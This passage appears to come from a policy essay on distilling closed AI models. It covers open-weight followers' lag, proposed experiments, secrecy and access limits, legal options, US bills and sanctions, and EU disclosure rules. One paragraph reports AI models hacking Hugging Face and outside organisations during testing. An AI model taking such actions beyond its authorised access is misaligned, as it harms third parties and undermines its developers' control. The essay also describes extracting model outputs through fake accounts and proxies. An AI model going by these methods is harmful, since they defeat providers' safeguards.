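Being behind also makes catching up cheaper, because methods improve in the meantime. Epoch AI's data allow a rough check. Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026, 173 days after GPT-5, and scored 148.2 on the capability index, against 150.0 for GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train and, much more speculatively, that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, or about 11 times as many. If better methods halve the computation needed every eight months, the rate given at the start for 2012 to 2023, the delay accounts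 for a factor of

2^(5.7/8) ≈ 1.6,

which leaves a factor of about 7 to explain. Distillation might account for that, but so might better engineering, tuning to benchmarks or a bad estimate for GPT-5. Differences this large also occur between companies that nobody has accused of copying each other. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4 is 5 × 10²⁶ operations, more than seven times its figure for GPT-5, yet Grok 4 scored only 147.4.

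### The argument over distillation

The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of the accused companies' strategy, but Lambert thinks it mainly supplies early SFT data. He cites GLM-5.3 as an example of progress through RL. Z.ai built it on the same base as GLM-5.2 and improved it only through further post-training, with more RL environments, more varied tasks and more computation. Interconnects points out that developers can't distil RL environments or the software for running them at scale. It adds that Z.ai is highly skilled, focuses on fewer uses than its American rivals, and leaves image input out of its main models. Chinese developers may also be buying the same RL environments that American developers use.

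However, GLM-5.3 is a poor test case. Anthropic counted over 3 million exchanges with Claude by Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) in June and July 2026, and the company announced GLM-5.3 in August. Post-training is where such data would be useful. Closed models can also help with the RL itself, as Claude did for Alibaba.

A better argument that followers could manage without closed models is that they have other ways to teach models to reason. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason through RL without first imitating examples of reasoning. If a model succeeds too rarely for RL to work, its developer can generate many attempts, fine-tune the model on the correct ones and repeat until it succeeds more often. The leading American companies also pay mathematicians, doctors and other experts to write out solutions, and China has plenty of experts who could do the same. Followers may use Claude mostly because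 it is cheaper and faster than organising experts.

This argument is convincing that followers could replace what closed models give them if they lost access, at least after some delay and expense. It is much weaker evidence of how little closed models have contributed so far, since a replaceable resource can still have saved a company a year of work. The cost of replacement would also vary. Alibaba can afford to hire experts and generate its own data, but a small independent laboratory might have no good substitute for a few thousand dollars' worth of API outputs. Losing access could hurt that laboratory more than the companies that providers are trying to stop.

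### Why a steady lag fits both explanations

Suppose closed models improve by 2 points a month on some index. One follower copies them four months late. Another never looks at them and also improves by 2 points a month, but started 8 points lower. Both are always four months and 8 points behind, so a chart of their scores can't show which one is copying.

The best closed models have improved by about two points a month on Epoch AI's index. The top closed model scored 159 in late April 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174 by November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. In May, the average gap between the best open-weight and closed models was 8 points.

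The two followers behave differently only if the closed models change pace. If closed models jumped 10 points, the copier would make a similar jump four months later, while the independent follower would keep gaining 2 points a month. In cybersecurity, open-weight models seem to have repeated the closed models' April 2026 jump about five months later. This suggests that they either learned something from the closed models or were developing the same methods slightly later.

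The jump in GLM-5.3's ability could have come from the demonstration of Mythos Preview, the outputs of GPT-5.5, Z.ai's own RL or all of these. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so followers could hardly have collected its answers in bulk, though they could read about its results and decide to train for the same tasks. GPT-5.5 was available through an API, and the American agencies say Z.ai collected billions of tokens from it.

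Other observations are just as hard to interpret. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 was weak at building exploits. That would make sense if K3's teachers had refused such requests, but K3 would have the same weakness if Moonshot had done little RL on exploits. Amazon's Ergo was almost six months behind at release, much further than K3.1 Pro, and Amazon is not among the companies the agencies accuse. This could mean that distillation gives Chinese companies an advantage, or that Moonshot is better at building models.

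The timing of the campaigns partly supports the sceptics. On the 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and has grown since, even though the largest reported campaigns came in 2026. If outputs were the main cause of followers' progress, more outputs should have narrowed the gap. But closed developers may have sped up over the same period, and the gap might have grown more without the outputs. AISI also found that the cybersecurity gap narrowed over roughly the same time.

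### Tests that could separate the explanations

The most direct test would be to train several copies of the same base model on the same prompts, with answers from different sources. One copy would learn from a closed model's answers, another from the developer's own filtered attempts, and a third from human experts. All of them would then go through the same RL and take private tests. The researchers could report the result as a saving in computation:

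saving = computation needed without closed-model answers / computation needed with them,

where both models must reach the same score. A result near 1 would support Lambert, and a result of 5 or more would be a serious problem for his view.

The Oxford experiments described earlier are a small step in this direction. They compared distillation followed by RL with RL alone, but only for small models and mathematics. The Qwen students gained least from the added distillation, perhaps because Qwen's base models had already seen a lot of chatbot text during pretraining. A better experiment would start with a base model pretrained on as little chatbot text as possible. The developers of a fully open model such as Olmo 3 could run this experiment if a provider gave permission, or a provider could run it with its own model as the teacher.

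When a provider cuts off some followers, researchers could also compare how those companies' lag changes with how it changes for companies that still have access. If the first group went from four months behind to seven, and the second from six to seven, the cutoff would seem to have added about two months to the first group's lag. The comparison should run for most of a year, because the companies that lost access would still have saved outputs and partly trained models. Anthropic's 19-day suspension of Fable 5 was far too short for such a comparison.

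Even then, a small effect would be hard to see. Moonshot's last two flagship models were 95 and 64 days behind when their weights came out, so the lag can differ by a month without any change in access. Followers might also keep getting outputs through reseller proxies, or switch to another provider or to an open-weight model that had learned from closed ones. If the government tightened chip exports at the same time, nobody could tell which measure had caused the change.

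Comparing different abilities within one company would avoid some of these problems. Fable refuses many cybersecurity requests but helps with ordinary programming, so a follower that depends on Fable's outputs should fall behind faster in cybersecurity than in programming. The current figures give no clear baseline for this comparison. Epoch AI estimates a longer lag in cybersecurity than in general ability, while CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 came out a week after Fable 5, so its results can't reflect the effect of Fable 5's safeguards.

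## Publishing less, restricting access and legal action

If reports, demonstrations and outputs shorten the lag, a closed developer can try to lengthen it again by publishing less, restricting access to its models, or turning to the courts or the government. Each choice would have some drawbacks for outside researchers, customers and the public.

### Holding back research

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 as an experiment in cautious publication. In February it published a paper on the model but released only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, because it feared people would use the largest to produce spam and fake news. It released bigger versions in May and August and the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November. By then, it had built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, and it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

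This staged release gave OpenAI about six months before someone else built a similar model. In August, two recent graduates of Brown University released their own version of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI had withheld the weights but published much of the method, so the episode doesn't show what would have happened if it had withheld both. The lack of misuse is also hard to interpret, because GPT-2 may have been too weak to help propagandists much.

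In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe asked whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. In computer security, publishing a flaw often helps defenders, because the software's maker can write a patch and send it to every user. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that this doesn't necessarily hold for AI. If a paper makes it easier to write convincing fraud emails, no software update can make the recipients harder to fool. The balance depends on whether attackers would soon have gotten the knowledge anyway, whether they can apply it, whether a fix exists, and how quickly the fix can reach everyone who needs it.

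By this reasoning, GPT-3's learning rate was fairly safe to publish, because a fraudster could not afford to train the model. A rival company could, however, and the fraudster would benefit if that company then released the weights of its model. A method for finding software flaws automatically is a harder case. Defenders can use it too, but a hospital may take months to install a patch, while an attacker can study the patch on the day it is released.

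Secrecy can also slow down safety research. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method developed partly to make AI systems do what people want. Publication let others test the method and discover its faults, such as a tendency to produce models that flatter their users. The same method later helped make ChatGPT possible, so a rule against publishing anything useful to competitors would have kept the method secret.

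Closed developers have already stopped publishing most of the details a follower would want, so further secrecy would probably gain them little. Followers now get many of their recipes from DeepSeek and other open-weight developers, and American companies can't stop those developers from publishing.

### Deciding who can use a model

Shevlane later used the term "structured access" for letting people use an AI system under controls instead of giving them the weights. An ordinary API is one example. A developer could also give some people more access than ordinary customers get, for example by letting vetted safety researchers read full reasoning traces or run experiments on the model's internals on the developer's own servers.

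A developer can also limit a model to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. This makes bulk collection harder to hide, but the developer loses sales and has to decide who deserves access. A volunteer who maintains widely used software may need help finding flaws as much as a large bank does, but is easier to overlook.

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If a developer also kept such a model secret, followers would have neither its outputs nor a public demonstration to learn from.

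Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Companies use their internal models to write code and run experiments, which can give a misbehaving model access to important systems. Hansen (2026) writes in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* that OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing them. This appears to be the break-in described earlier. Hansen adds that models from Anthropic and Meta have also hacked outside organisations.

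Keeping a model for internal use also leaves the public and regulators uninformed, so people can't use the time before followers catch up to prepare. If a company spent a year privately using a model that could hack into banks, and a follower then released an open-weight equivalent, the banks would have missed a year in which they could have prepared. Followers might also get some of the hidden model's abilities indirectly if the company uses it to train the weaker models it sells, because followers can distil those.

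### Contracts, copyright and trade secrets

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models. A follower that agrees to these terms and ignores them has probably broken a contract, and the provider can close its account. Winning damages is much harder, because the provider has to prove who was behind any accounts opened under false names, find a court whose judgment the follower can't ignore, and show how much the breach cost it. A company that bought transcripts from a data vendor may never have agreed to the terms.

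Copyright is unlikely to give developers much protection for their models' outputs. American copyright law requires a human author, and the US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that writing a prompt is generally not enough to make someone the author of the output. OpenAI's terms also transfer any rights it has in an output to the customer. Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that this weakens terms of service too, because a court might not let a company use them to claim exclusive rights that copyright law denies it.

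AI companies that defend training on other people's work as fair use will also have some trouble arguing that training on their own outputs is theft. Johnson (2026) points out in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that media organisations and artists are suing AI companies for training on their work without permission.

Trade secret law looks more promising. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It permits reverse engineering but not misrepresentation, so a follower that opens thousands of accounts under false names is in a weaker position than one that queries the model under its own name. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that using a program to copy millions of insurance quotes from a public website could be unlawful, even though anyone could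 look up a single quote. A provider could make a similar argument about copying its model's outputs in bulk. It would probably have a better case for reasoning traces, which it hides, than for answers it sells to everyone.

How courts would apply these rules to distillation is unsettled. The White House considers the trade secrets act and the main federal anti-hacking law inadequate against large-scale extraction, according to a Taiwanese news report (何, 2026, *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*).

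### What the US government has done

In a memo issued on 23 April 2026, known as NSTM-4, the White House promised to share information about distillation campaigns with American companies, help those companies coordinate, develop best practices with them, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. The memo imposed no penalties. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) reports that the State Department also told its diplomats to raise the issue abroad and sent a formal protest to Beijing. The Chinese embassy called the accusations "pure slander."

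The most ambitious bill is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in April. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the government would have 180 days to identify the foreign companies that had extracted capabilities from American models and the networks that supplied their fraudulent accounts. It would publish an "Attackers List," and officials would then vote on whether to add each company to the Entity List, a trade blacklist that restricts exports of American technology to listed companies. The president could also choose to freeze a company's American assets.

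Just Security defends the president's discretion to delay or withdraw sanctions as a bargaining tool. It also argues that the assessments could show how much each Chinese developer relies on distillation.

Other measures are narrower, and several are still proposals:

| Measure | Latest reported status | What it does or would do |
|---|---|---|
| White House memo NSTM-4 | Issued 23 April 2026 | Promises information sharing and possible penalties |
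| NSA, CISA and FBI advisory | Issued 8 September 2026 | Recommends defences to providers |
| Commerce Department rule on overseas computing | In force since 19 November 2026 | Requires licences, to limit Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips abroad |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Not law by mid-November 2026 | Would name extractors and allow sanctions |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | Not law by mid-October 2026 | Would bar the Defense Department from using many Chinese models and their derivatives |
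| China FIREWALL Act | Introduced 1 October 2026 | Would bar the federal government from buying Chinese models or software built on them |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Announced 22 October 2026 | Would create voluntary standards against distillation |

Any of these bills that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to introduce them again.

No sanctions for distillation appear to be in force as of early December 2026. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List in June, but that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a post on X that sanctions were an option (quoted in ICT Business, *China Responds to US AI Sanctions Threat*). By mid-October,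 the government had not added any developer to the list over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China were still recommending that the government "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction."

Being on the US Entity List may not stop a company from distilling closed models. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, well before the campaign that Anthropic reported. The list limits what American companies can export to Zhipu, but resellers who provide access to models through proxies don't check it.

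### Would these measures slow followers down?

Uren thinks promises of information sharing and best practices resemble the measures that failed to stop Chinese theft of intellectual property over the past 20 years. In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026), Uren adds that a large grey market in American AI serves students, professors and programmers in China as well as followers, often at 70% to 90% below official prices. If forged documents fail an identity check, sellers may travel to poor countries and recruit people to complete it in person.

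At those discounts, the $40,000 of outputs in the earlier example would cost between $4,000 and $12,000. But some sellers secretly substitute cheaper models, so a follower that thinks it is buying Claude's answers may be training on a worse model's answers.

Uren concludes that the market would adapt to almost any measure short of an outright ban. He says the export controls that briefly took Fable 5 off the market in June probably would have stopped Chinese companies from distilling it, but only because the controls kept nearly everyone from using it.

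More recent reporting suggests that companies' own defences can have some effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai (Zhipu) had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but missed the date, partly, according to one unnamed person, because safeguards against distillation had improved. GLM-5.5 is also about four times the size of the model Z.ai released that month, which could easily cause delays by itself. Anthropic says its latest safeguards have cut the reasoning text that followers can extract by at least 90%, according to Zhou. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, has suggested that such defences reduce the need for the government to intervene.

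Cooperation between providers could strengthen these defences, but antitrust law discourages it. Rivals that exchange information about customers can appear to be colluding. According to Just Security, narrow exchanges about fraudulent accounts would probably be legal, but company lawyers tend to be cautious. Just Security recommends a joint statement from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, like the one they issued on cybersecurity in 2014, followed by an antitrust exemption passed by Congress.

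Uren would rather tighten export controls on chips, and the November rule does some of this. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double from six months to at least a year if it loses its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times. Suppose each new model is two months behind the best closed model when it comes out, and the lag grows until the next release. With releases every six months, the lag averages

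2 + 6/2 = 5 months.

With releases every twelve months, it averages 8. That assumes later models are just as close to the frontier at release, which may be optimistic for a company that has lost many of its chips.

China has promised to respond to any sanctions. In July, its commerce ministry, MOFCOM, accused the United States of "AI hegemonism" and said it would take "all necessary measures" if American actions caused substantive harm to China's interests, but did not specify the measures. The House committees report that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. This would hurt American companies that rely on Chinese models, but Chinese developers would also lose customers and influence abroad. Even so, the threats have probably made sanctions less likely, since the administration had already shelved the Entity List additions to avoid a dispute.

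### Who a loose definition would catch

Nathan Lambert's *The Distillation Panic*, published in May 2026, warns that loose definitions of distillation would also cover legitimate research and American companies that build on open-weight models. The bills give some reason for this concern.

According to 何, critics of the Model Theft Act say it relies too heavily on whether a company broke a provider's terms of service. Those terms differ between providers and can change at any time, so a provider could in effect change the test for a federal sanction by editing its website. A university laboratory in Beijing that openly repeated the s1 experiment with a closed model and published the results might count as an attacker under this test. The critics would require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction of a model's capabilities, which would cover a company with thousands of fake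 accounts but not this laboratory.

They also want explicit protection for open-source development and safety research, and a public summary of the evidence against each company on the list. Some of the dates in the September advisory can't be right, which shows why such a summary would be useful.

According to Zhou, Section 1651 of the defence bill covers models "substantially derived" from restricted ones, including by fine-tuning or distillation. The American-led s1 project fine-tuned one of Alibaba's Qwen models, so the Defense Department would presumably have to avoid the resulting model. Zhou expects American companies that sell to the government to use fewer Chinese models even where the rules allow them.

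Just Security says freezing a Chinese developer's assets would raise hard questions for American businesses that have built products on that developer's open-weight models, and suggests exemptions and time to adjust. MOFCOM claims that nearly 200 American start-ups have asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models.

The AI Cyber Defense Act would at least start with a definition. Johnson reports that it would require the National Institute of Standards and Technology to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing between developers of open models. The institute's standards would be voluntary, so a mistake in the definition would do less damage than one in a sanctions law.

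### What developers have to disclose

While Congress considers how to keep knowledge from spreading, the European Union's AI Act requires developers to share some of it. Providers of general-purpose models must document the architecture, number of parameters, training methods, data and computation, much of which closed developers stopped publishing after GPT-3. But they have to show most of this documentation only to regulators who ask for it, and the regulators must protect trade secrets. Companies that build a model into their own products are entitled to a shorter version, which a follower could try to get by posing as one of these companies.

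The public gets a summary of the training data. On the Commission's template, providers give the size of the text data in only three bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. GPT-3 and Chinchilla would fall in the same band, although Chinchilla's training run used almost five times as many tokens. Providers also have to list the websites that supplied the most data. A publisher can use this list to look for its own articles, but a follower can't learn from it how to filter or mix the data.

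Developers of models that pose systemic risk have stricter duties, including safety testing and reporting serious incidents. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk, and the Commission can also designate smaller models. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 is well above this threshold and Kimi K2.5 is below it. A developer that saves enough computation by distilling another developer's model could therefore avoid some of the duties that apply to the original developer.

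These duties mostly concern models that companies put on the market, so the Act does little to regulate models used only internally. A California law that took effect in January 2026 addresses internal use more directly, requiring the largest developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from such use. The state can keep these summaries confidential, so officials might learn of a danger that the public and competitors don't know about.

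Developers must also state in the EU template whether they trained their model on AI-generated data, including data from distillation, and which commercially available models produced it. A Chinese company that offers a model in Europe after secretly training it on Claude's outputs would have to disclose this or answer falsely. Regulators would struggle to check the answer from outside, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.
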